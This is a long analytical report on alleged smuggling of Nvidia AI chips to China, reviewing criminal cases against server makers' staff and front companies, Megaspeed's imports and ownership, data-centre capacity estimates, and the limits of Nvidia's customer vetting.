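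Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong, whose New York firm provided IT services to internet cafés, supermarkets and karaoke businesses, of directing the relabelling. They accuse Benlin Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing data centre company, of helping to recover GPUs that the group believed an undercover agent had stolen. The group paid $1 million for them. Yuan also allegedly helped invent a story to tell BIS about who the customer was. Both men have pleaded not guilty.

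The $160 million figure is roughly what Hsu initially agreed to pay Lenovo for some 7,000 GPUs, and it includes attempted exports. Fox puts the company's actual purchases at $60 million or more.

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that Nvidia is not to blame if its own checks are perfect and a server builder's are poor. That seems right for Hsu's first order, since only Lenovo dealt with him. His argument is weaker if the same builder fails repeatedly and Nvidia hears about it, because Nvidia decides which builders get its chips.

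In the Florida case, agents arrested alleged smugglers Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen in November 2025. Their front company, Janford Realtor of Tampa, had never taken part in a property transaction, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Raymond's electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied Nvidia GPUs to the group, which sent them through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 took 400 A100s to China. Investigators stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The group received more than $3.89 million from China.

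An estate agent buying AI chips is about as clear a red flag as BIS's example of a bakery ordering lasers. But the red flag doesn't help if the person who sees it is part of the scheme. A distributor that sold to Raymond would have seen an ordinary electronics company. Raymond faces two counts of illegal export and Ho faces four, so someone else may have supplied the other shipments. If that seller dealt directly with Janford, it had much less excuse for missing the red flag.

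### Supermicro's executives and its compliance team

In the largest case, prosecutors in New York in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of the server maker Supermicro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office. They also charged Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they call a "fixer".

Liaw and Steven Chang allegedly directed executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers as though for its own use. Supermicro delivered them, often from US factories through its site in Taiwan. The buyer then had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the chips included H100s, H200s and the more powerful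 B200.

The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. News reports often give that figure as the value of the servers that went to China. Prosecutors give a figure for the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went to China. That is more than the entire alleged EarthMade scheme.

A compliance team normally relies on sales staff to explain who a customer is and why it needs so many machines. At Supermicro, senior people on the sales side allegedly worked with the buyer's executives to prepare records falsely naming the buyer as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the orders.

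When Supermicro audited the buyer in August 2025, the same people allegedly showed inspectors non-working copies of servers that were already in China. The compliance team recorded 2,107 machines. According to EconoTimes's account of the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia, which would be a serious lapse if true.

That December, Sun and others allegedly moved serial-number stickers onto some of the copies before a Commerce Department inspection, preparing the same deception for the US government that the buyer had prepared for its supplier. Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

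Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to the three original charges of conspiring to break export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States. He also pleaded guilty to a fourth charge, conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to give information and testify if prosecutors ask.

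Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Supermicro's board. Steven Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant, and in August it said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. That statement does not cover Liaw, and a company is harder to separate from what a co-founder on its board knew than from what a junior salesman knew. Prosecutors have nevertheless treated Supermicro's compliance team as a target of the deception.

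The Washington Times suggested that changes in US policy, such as licensing H200 sales to China, could make the case difficult to prosecute. A jury might find it strange that the government prosecutes some chip exports to China while licensing others. But the policy changes should give the defence very little legal help, because the shipments had no licence and not all the chips were H200s.

The Justice Department's announcement does not mention Nvidia's checks on the Southeast Asian buyer. But Nvidia asks for corporate records from the kind of bulk buyer that spends $2.5 billion in two years, so it is fair to ask whether Nvidia screened this customer and what the company found. On 18 November, AppleInsider's *Nvidia's chip smuggling scandal goes deeper than Jensen Huang* (2026) described another Nvidia executive as "dragged into" the case. That phrase could cover anything from a mention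 in an email to a criminal investigation, and it does not amount to a charge.

### The Thai orders that failed

Some false buyers did not get their chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, over attempts to buy servers in the name of Thai companies. In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

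The seller was a California hardware company, probably Supermicro, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. That January, the company became suspicious when English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to an email exchange about the compliance review. It replied that Zheng's firm was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai customer was on the exchange.

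In February the chipmaker tried to verify the Thai end user but could not. The server maker put the order on hold and refunded the money. English tried again in April with a second Thai company, but that deal also failed.

Nvidia told CRN that the smugglers "failed to clear our diligence process", which leaves little doubt that Nvidia was the chip maker. The episode is the best evidence in the criminal cases that Nvidia's checks can work. It also weakens the defence that Nvidia cannot see beyond the server maker, because in early 2024 its staff could identify and investigate the supposed end user before any chips shipped.

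These smugglers were careless, though. They revealed their Hong Kong partner in an email about compliance. Zheng's company supposedly sold fitness electronics. When Kelly passed on a request for details about English's company, English replied that he had faked them weeks earlier. Zheng told Kelly to remove China from a message seeking new partners, and added that things they only talked about couldn't be used as evidence. The messages were on Kelly's phone when border officers detained it in February 2026.

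In early 2024, an anonymous tipster also emailed BIS screenshots of the group's messages, CRN reported. The companies stopped the sale within weeks of becoming suspicious, but the arrests came about two years later.

During the same period, the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case was buying far more equipment, apparently from the same server maker. If both sets of charges are right, the successful buyer differed mainly in having rented warehouses to show inspectors and having accomplices in Supermicro's management. Two cases are not many to generalise from, but they suggest that checking whether the end user exists will stop an amateur and may not stop a real company that lies about what it does with the servers.

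### The Nvidia manager in the Taiwanese case

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with B300 chips, part of the Blackwell generation. The defendants include two former Supermicro employees and an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang, who is not the Steven Chang in the US case. Most reports give nine defendants, but the headline of Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives eight. The indictment was the first known of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

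Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong. The other 56 remain in Taiwan after an attempt to send them failed. Some defendants allegedly set up a company in Japan, and some created fake websites and false information to get around the controls, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press report.

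If each server held eight chips, the whole scheme involved about 1,040, far fewer than in the Supermicro case. The manager's alleged role matters more than the quantity. Prosecutors call him the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips. They also write that Nvidia's sales of such servers require a strict review, and that company staff must visit any customer that buys more than eight.

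On this account, Nvidia had a check that might have exposed the false customers, but one of the people responsible for it let the chips through. The 50 servers that went through Indonesia should have prompted a visit to the customer, unless the buyers had split them into small orders. The eight that went through Japan were just few enough not to require a visit, which may be a coincidence.

Selling GPUs to China is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors there have relied on laws against fraud and false documents, according to Tom's Hardware. They searched the manager's home and workplace on 24 July and detained him on suspicion of falsifying business documents. They now want the maximum five-year sentence for him and three others. Their complaint that he showed a "clearly poor attitude" after the offence probably means he has not confessed. In July the authorities said they were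 not investigating Nvidia as a company.

A conviction of the manager would be worse for Nvidia than anything in the US cases so far. If he knew where the servers were going, US officials could try to attribute that knowledge to the company. Nvidia could respond that he deceived his employer, as prosecutors say Liaw deceived Supermicro. The strength of that defense would depend on whether he acted for private gain or to make sales for Nvidia, and whether his superiors had any warning.

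### Who is accused

Nvidia is not a defendant in any of the five US cases. EconoTimes reported on 1 December that the Supermicro case named neither Nvidia nor Supermicro as a defendant. Lenovo is not a defendant either, and The Wire China found no indication in court documents that the company took part in Hsu's scheme.

| Case | Defendants | Main charges | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
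| EarthMade | Greg Lui | Conspiracy to break export controls; smuggling; conspiracy to launder money | Arrest on 1 October 2026 |
| Supermicro | Willy Sun | Four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls | Guilty plea; sentencing due on 8 September 2027 |
| Supermicro | Wally Liaw, Steven Chang | Conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle and defraud the United States | Liaw due in court on 3 May 2027; Chang at large |
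| Gatekeeper | Alan Hao Hsu, Hao Global | Smuggling and unlawful export | Guilty pleas in October 2025; Hsu's sentencing set for February 2026 |
| Gatekeeper | Fanyue Gong, Benlin Yuan | Gong: conspiracy to smuggle; Yuan: conspiracy to break export controls | Not guilty pleas |
| Florida | Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li, Jing Chen | Export violations, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money | Arrests in November 2025 |
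| Thai orders | Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly, Tommy Shad English | Conspiracy to smuggle and break export controls | Arrests in March 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | Nine people, including an Nvidia manager | False documents and related offences | Indictment on 24 August 2026 |

Some of these cases may have gone further than the table shows. EconoTimes reviewed the records of five US prosecutions and found guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

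### What indictments can and cannot establish

Indictments are good evidence about smuggling methods because prosecutors have messages, bank records and surveillance footage that no journalist or compliance officer could get, and they expect to defend their account in court. In nearly all of the cases, the buyers named an end user in a country where an honest sale needed no licence. In several, a company with no obvious use for AI chips placed the order or paid for it.

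Those warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were in 2024. Investigators later connected EarthMade's suppliers, payers and freight records, but at the time each company involved had one part of that information, and Nvidia may have had none.

The cases are poor evidence of how common smuggling is. Tips helped start at least two of the investigations, so what the authorities find depends partly on who chooses to talk. Smugglers who make fewer mistakes are also less likely to be prosecuted. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, asked The Wire China how many more schemes like Gatekeeper there are, which can't be determined from indictments.

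Adding up the sums would not give the total because they cover different things. The EarthMade figure is for goods that allegedly went to China, the Gatekeeper figure includes attempts, and the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case is for purchases.

The dates of the charges also don't reliably show whether smuggling is growing. Lui's alleged shipments were in 2023 and 2024, but his arrest came in October 2026. A run of new cases may mean that smuggling has increased, or only that investigators are catching up with old shipments.

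The US cases barely address whether Nvidia was negligent, because prosecutors have to prove what the defendants did, not whether a company two steps up the supply chain should have asked more questions. Prosecutors also have some reason to present sellers as victims, because evidence that a compliance team was deceived helps prove fraud. Describing Supermicro's or Lenovo's staff as deceived therefore does not mean that anyone has judged their checks adequate.

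The lack of charges against Nvidia does not clear it of carelessness, because a company can be careless without the wilfulness needed for a criminal conviction. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China but that the company had complied with export law. Both statements were consistent with the US charges, as The Hitavada's *Jensen Huang concedes Nvidia chips have been smuggled* (2026) reported them.

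Court proceedings in 2027 may produce better evidence about Nvidia's conduct. Sun, who worked with the buyer in the Supermicro case, may have to testify and could know whether anyone from Nvidia asked about the servers. If the Keelung court tries the Nvidia manager, it will have to examine how he approved the release of the B300 chips and what he had been told about the customers.

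## What trade and ownership records show about Megaspeed and other customers

Most of the front companies in the criminal cases bought from sellers other than Nvidia, which may never have heard of them. By contrast, Nvidia approved Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, as a partner, visited it several times and says it later cut the company off. Megaspeed is not a defendant in any of those cases and denies breaking any law, but the US Justice Department and Singapore's police are investigating it. Customs data, company registers and loan filings document much of its business, so Nvidia's statements about the company can be compared with other evidence.

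### Approval within four days

In 2023, the Chinese gaming and cloud computing company 7Road split off its overseas operation in Singapore and renamed it Megaspeed. 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), a New York Times investigation reprinted by ABS News Service. Megaspeed's first managing director, Alice Huang, had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that invested in 7Road.

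Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation, and Megaspeed went on to become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg article. The Financial Times reports that Nvidia asks bulk buyers for at least three years of corporate records, which such a new company would not have had. Nvidia may have accepted the records of the old 7Road subsidiary, but those would have shown a Chinese parent. It may instead have introduced the requirement later, or applied it only when a partner placed large orders.

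Nvidia says Megaspeed raised no red flags. A spokesman told the Times that Nvidia's compliance team had concluded that Megaspeed's sole owner had its headquarters outside China and that there were "no China shareholders". This mattered because the licence requirement also applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

The statement identifies only Megaspeed's immediate owner. C4ADS traced the ownership further and found a web of ultimate beneficial owners (the people who ultimately profit from a company) who "may have ties" to China. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) uses corporate records to connect the company to past Chinese state investment. Neither finding establishes that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent when the chips arrived, because the first shows only possible ties and the second shows past investment, which does not prove current control.

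Nvidia may therefore have been right about the law. Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official in the Biden administration, told the Times that the ownership claims and possible ties to sanctioned entities should still have made Nvidia's executives hesitate. He seems to be right. Nvidia could have searched a company register in four days, but it could not have learned there how a business with no trading history would pay for billions of dollars' worth of servers.

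The Times could not find out where the money came from either. The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) links to a report that traces a financing connection between Megaspeed and the Chinese technology company Alibaba through units in Singapore and Malaysia. If Alibaba helped pay for the servers, it probably planned to use some of them. US rules at the time largely permitted remote use, so this would not necessarily have been illegal, but a seller that asked about the financing would have learned who Megaspeed's own customer was.

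### Reading the customs data

Importers have to declare what they bring into a country, who sent it and what it is worth. Companies such as ImportGenius collect these declarations and sell access to them. The Times found in Malaysia's records that Speedmatrix, a subsidiary Megaspeed set up in early 2024, began receiving multimillion-dollar shipments of Nvidia hardware that summer. It bought about $1 billion worth in three months and roughly another $1 billion over the following nine.

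Most of the imported hardware came from Aivres, a Californian server maker, so the sales appeared to be from a US company to a Malaysian one. The reporters needed the ownership databases WireScreen and Sayari to connect Aivres to Inspur and Megaspeed to 7Road's investors. They also visited the listed addresses and found a data centre and a shopping mall in Malaysia, a near-empty office in Singapore and a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur. The near-empty office is weak evidence because a company that rents out servers needs few staff, but the size of the imports is much stronger evidence.

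Sources agree more closely on the total value of Megaspeed's imports than on their timing. C4ADS puts the imports at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025. Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026) quotes CNN's figure of more than $4 billion, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026) relays a later New York Times count of at least $4.8 billion for one affiliate. But the Financial Times found $4.6 billion in shipments from Aivres alone in the year from December 2024.

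The dates matter because Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. If the first Times investigation captured all the early shipments, about $2 billion worth had arrived by then, and more than half of the $4.6 billion came later. But the reporters may have missed some early shipments, because commercial customs databases are often incomplete and companies describe the same product in different ways.

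Import records also reveal little about where goods went next. A smuggler has little reason to declare a restricted chip accurately on the way out, and the Gatekeeper group allegedly called its GPUs "adapters". C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, but they were worth only about $13.4 million, equal to 0.3% of Megaspeed's imports. It also found Chinese universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS thinks these figures almost certainly understate the problem, and it is very likely right, because it counted only chips named in the documents.

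William George, a trade data investigator, told CNN it was "incredibly hard" to look at Megaspeed and not see a Chinese state-sponsored network for getting around US controls. The records show that Megaspeed, which has Chinese origins, bought enormous quantities of hardware from the affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese company, but they don't show the hardware leaving Malaysia. Investigators therefore had to look for the servers some other way.

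### How many chips a data centre can hold

In December 2025 Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's Nvidia imports did not match what appeared to be running in its known data centres, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). US officials noticed a similar discrepancy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Imports can be compared with data centre capacity because a building's power supply limits how many AI servers can run there.

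An eight-GPU H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so one megawatt can run about 100 servers, or 800 chips. Blackwell chips often come in racks of 72. A rack of B200s draws very roughly 130 kilowatts and a rack of the newer GB300s about 140, so a megawatt can run a little over 500 chips of either kind.

Megaspeed's former space at a Bridge Data Centres facility in Malaysia came with 68.4 megawatts of power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Bridge, which the investment firm Bain Capital owns, replaced Megaspeed there with another cloud company, Zenlayer, Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reported.

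The number of chips that $4.6 billion buys depends on the price. The EarthMade order works out at about $35,000 per H200, including its share of the server. GB300s that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 had a declared value of about $45,000 each. Aolani Cloud, another Southeast Asian customer of Aivres, ordered about 36,000 B200s that could cost more than $2.5 billion, or $69,000 per chip, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026).

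| If all the hardware were | Chips per megawatt | Chips that 68.4 MW can run | Chips that $4.6 billion buys | Power needed to run them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 servers at $35,000 a chip | 800 | 55,000 | 131,000 | 164 MW |
| GB300 racks at $45,000 a chip | 514 | 35,000 | 102,000 | 199 MW |
| B200 racks at $69,000 a chip | 554 | 38,000 | 66,000 | 120 MW |

Megaspeed bought a mixture of hardware, so the share that the Bridge site could run is probably between the figures in these rows. Across the rows, that share is at most a little over half and could be only a third. It would be lower if the 68.4 megawatts also had to power the cooling.

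That leaves roughly 50 to 130 megawatts of servers that would have to be elsewhere. Megaspeed had other sites, including some in Indonesia, and Nvidia told the US government that it had visited eight data centre operators. The other seven would each need to hold 7 to 19 megawatts on average, which is quite possible, so the size of the Bridge site does not prove that anything was missing. Anyone with the import figures could have used that size to calculate, before visiting, how much equipment to expect elsewhere.

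Even a real shortfall could have an innocent explanation. A fast-growing company may receive servers before its data centre is ready, and servers still in boxes use no power. Nvidia said the missing hardware was in warehouses. But storing billions of dollars' worth of chips is expensive, because they lose value every time Nvidia releases a better one, so this explanation becomes less convincing the longer the chips are said to have been in storage.

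The check also can't show that servers are where they should be. A data centre may have plenty of power but few servers, or, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, a warehouse may be full of non-working copies.

### What Nvidia said its visits found

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the New York Times in October 2025 that the company had visited Megaspeed's facilities multiple times, most recently that week. He said its staff "found no evidence of diversion" and saw a "small commercial cloud" of a kind that US rules allow. Megaspeed said it was operating "fully in compliance with all applicable laws", including US export controls.

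Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia and had by then imported at least $2 billion worth of hardware, or roughly 57,000 chips at the EarthMade price, so "small" is an odd description of it. If Nvidia's staff saw a small operation, the obvious next question was where the rest of the equipment was.

Nvidia's account changed in late 2025. In mid-November it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia said in December it had checked more warehouses, which held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found there. If some hardware was still missing in December, the November checks had not accounted for all of it.

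Bloomberg also contacted the eight data centre operators. Two said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on their statements. The machines could have been there under another name, such as Speedmatrix, or have left since the visits. An inspection record with dates and serial numbers would show whether the machines were there during the visits.

The most damaging finding for Nvidia's checks is that the company undercounted Megaspeed's chips. Bloomberg found that the figure Nvidia gave US officials for Megaspeed's purchases through Nvidia's hardware partners was 50,000 chips too low. That is about two-fifths to three-quarters of the chips that $4.6 billion would buy, depending on the price. With a total that low, Nvidia could visit every site, find every chip on its list and still miss tens of thousands. The undercount alone does not show that any chip went to China,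 and it may have happened because server makers failed to report their sales. But Nvidia had approved this customer itself and was answering the US government's questions about it, so it had good reason to get the number right.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department reported by The Business Times. On 24 June 2025, BIS inspected Megaspeed with Alice Huang present. The inspection was a voluntary post-shipment verification, which checks that exported goods are at the location listed in their export papers. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) confirms the visit but does not give its result.

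Singapore's police and customs had opened their own case in February 2025. The suspected offence is false declarations about server purchases. Companies under investigation bought servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police want to know whether the servers then went elsewhere. Some news reports describe the case as an inquiry into export control violations, but the ministry says Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls.

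They have had trouble finding out, because the relevant records are in other countries. The ministry says that Supermicro, which supplied servers relevant to the case, gave only limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the US government for help had produced little by November 2026. This is Singapore's account, but if it is accurate, Supermicro held information that could have helped locate the servers, and police investigating the same suspected diversion as US officials could not get it. Investigations of Megaspeed and six people continue.

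### The imports after June 2025

In May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month, according to the joint statement. An Nvidia spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the ban covered all sales and shipments and was still in place in November 2026.

Bloomberg found from Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. They would fill about 244 racks, each roughly the size of a very large fridge.

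Nvidia says that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. This exception could explain small deliveries, but it is a poor explanation for 17,544 units of what was then Nvidia's newest data centre chip. That many replacements would be plausible only if Megaspeed already owned a very large number of these chips and nearly all of them had failed.

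The chips more plausibly came from a server maker. If Nvidia's ban covered only its own sales to Megaspeed, a company such as Aivres could have kept filling Megaspeed's orders with chips bought from Nvidia. Old stock is unlikely to account for the whole shipment, because server makers only began delivering GB300 systems in mid-2025. Nvidia would therefore probably have supplied many of these chips after it had stopped trusting Megaspeed. This makes the date of the ban less important than whether Nvidia told its partners about it and whether anyone checked that they complied.

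The customs records could also be wrong about the product or the recipient. An error of $787 million would be unusual, but the server maker's delivery papers would be better evidence than a database entry.

Nvidia's explanations for the ban are also inconsistent. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and was told it did not. That is compatible with a voluntary ban five months earlier, but it would be an odd point to emphasise if the ban was already in place. In about August 2026 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official that the company had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call. The government's statement supports the June 2025 date, so there probably was a listing. But it seems to have had less effect than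 the word "ban" suggests, and Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026.

The US added Megaspeed to the Entity List later that month. The restrictions apply to server makers and dealers as well as Nvidia, although Shilov (2026) points to a possible gap for less powerful chips in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

### Blackwell hardware in Shanghai

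Loan documents place restricted chips in a building in China with ties to Megaspeed. Shanghai Shuoyao, a Chinese company, offered Nvidia hardware as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The bank's filings gave a serial number that identified a GB300 rack at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the same facility when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

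This is better evidence of diversion than anything in the import data. Blackwell chips have always needed a licence for export to China, and a borrower that invents its collateral risks a fraud charge. At least one such system appears to have reached Shanghai, although Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, once argued that they were too big to smuggle, since a rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

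But the filings do not show that the rack came from Megaspeed. Two other companies installed the equipment, and a link between the building and a person does not show where the rack came from. The serial number could resolve this, because the manufacturer should know which customer first received the rack and could compare that name with the chain of later owners.

A similar case shows why the chip model and date of sale matter. *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner's Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Aperia Cloud Services, another Nvidia partner in Singapore, bought Dell servers with H800 chips. Chinese government filings later linked the servers to a Shanghai AI company. Nvidia could sell the H800 in China until late 2023, so sending the servers to Shanghai before then may not have broken any US rule. Bloomberg did not say how the Shanghai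 company acquired them.

### Alice Huang and the conflict of interest

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, was spun off from the Chinese gaming company 7Road in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products, and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted. Purchase and ownership records can show how much Megaspeed bought and its links to China, but they don't by themselves establish that chips were smuggled there.

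The relationship would matter for customer vetting even if every espionage claim were false. Compliance staff who doubted Megaspeed would have had to recommend refusing a company whose executive was close to their own boss. No public evidence shows that he influenced a decision about Megaspeed, and he called the company's ties with Nvidia routine. The Times could not establish when he and the executive first met, so it is unclear whether they knew each other when Nvidia approved Megaspeed in 2023. The earliest meeting the Times documented was in a Taipei bar in June 2024, a few weeks before the large shipments began.

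Nvidia's Teter also told the White House official that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she made out. Singapore's ministry says she was the company's then chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers, and that she knowingly gave the police inaccurate information to downplay her role. The Singapore authorities gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. If the ministry is right, Nvidia either misjudged who ran its largest customer in the region or repeated that customer's version of events.

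In the late summer of 2025, Teter had also phoned Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for chip controls, to ask whether BIS had a role in Singapore's treatment of her. It is unusual for a general counsel to ask the official who regulates his company about a customer's legal trouble, particularly when the company had supposedly stopped supplying that customer, although a supplier might reasonably want to know.

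### Chinese-owned customers in California

The ownership problem is clearer for two Nvidia customers, RiCloud AI and Aivres, because the Chinese parent is not in dispute. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified both companies, using analysis by C4ADS.

RiCloud AI, a data centre company in San Jose, belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, which is based in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong. Yuxing's chief executive has a degree in national defence mobilisation from a Chinese military university. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, according to Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*. Like Megaspeed, RiCloud was far too new to have three years of its own records, but its parent had plenty, and they would have shown Nvidia at once that RiCloud was Chinese-owned.

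One of RiCloud's deals looks like a textbook red flag. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 servers with B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky company, for $120 million. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) put the whisky company's profit the year before at $609,000, so the lease was worth nearly 200 times its annual profit. The company may have found investors and real computing customers, but RiCloud would need to see evidence of both, and Nvidia would have good reason to ask RiCloud for it.

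Aivres is much bigger and is in Nvidia's highest partnership tier. It changed its name from Inspur after the United States blacklisted its parent. Around $3 billion of its $5.6 billion in exports to Southeast Asia was computers with Blackwell chips. Its buyers included Megaspeed and Aolani, which provide AI cloud services to Chinese companies including Alibaba, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026), citing the New York Times.

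The US government has not accused either California company of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026), and CBS does not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law in its report. Whether a deal was lawful depends on where the chips went and who received them.

| Transaction before 19 November 2026 | Position under US rules |
|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to RiCloud or Aivres for delivery in California | Generally lawful without a licence, unless Nvidia knew of a planned violation |
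| Aivres ships servers to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent | Generally lawful, unless Aivres knew they would go on to China |
| Either company ships servers to a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Malaysia | Needed a licence |
| A Malaysian operator rents its servers to ByteDance over the internet | Generally lawful |
| Anyone ships Blackwell servers to China | Unlawful without a licence |

Aolani fits the fourth row. It planned to install about 500 systems in Malaysia for ByteDance, which intended to use them for research and development outside China. Nobody had to hide this arrangement, though it involved a very large supply of computing power to a Chinese company. Such customers may have been a big part of the regional market. According to a CNBC report that Deutscher cited, companies put an unusually high number of Nvidia GPUs, including thousands of B300s, up for sale after the November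 2026 rule, and the sellers had apparently intended them for data centres with Chinese users.

Nvidia's own sales to RiCloud and Aivres were generally lawful. The fair questions for the company are therefore why it gave Inspur's affiliate its top partner status, and what it did when that affiliate sent billions of dollars' worth of servers to a customer already under investigation.

CBS also examined Topmost, a company with reported links to a California businessman facing smuggling charges. Topmost's website calls it an authorised reseller for 2CRSi, a server maker that uses Nvidia's chips. In October 2026, 2CRSi disclosed a grand jury subpoena about a client that it said "we ourselves had reported to the authorities". If 2CRSi did report the client, it did what BIS asks of sellers that see a red flag.

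On 4 December, CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) reported that an Nvidia partner in Southeast Asia, which describes itself as a "core strategic partner", is partly owned by the Chinese government and works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. Whether Nvidia's sales to the company needed a licence depends largely on the size of the government's stake and who controls the company, because partial ownership does not automatically make the Chinese state its ultimate parent.

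## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled and whether smuggling is growing

According to Engadget's headline, Nvidia's smuggling problem is getting worse. That could mean that smugglers move more chips each year, that they take a larger share of what Nvidia makes, or that more cases come to light. Court files and company registers document individual customers, not the overall trend. By the best available estimates, smugglers moved considerably more chips in 2025 than in 2024, but their share of Nvidia's total output probably changed little. The estimates stop at the end of 2025, so they don't cover the nine months before the headline.

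### Early estimates

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after October 2023, when China lost legal access to the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good as the banned chips. Gregory Allen, a technology policy researcher, wrote in testimony to a House committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before that month. Industry sources told him that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024.

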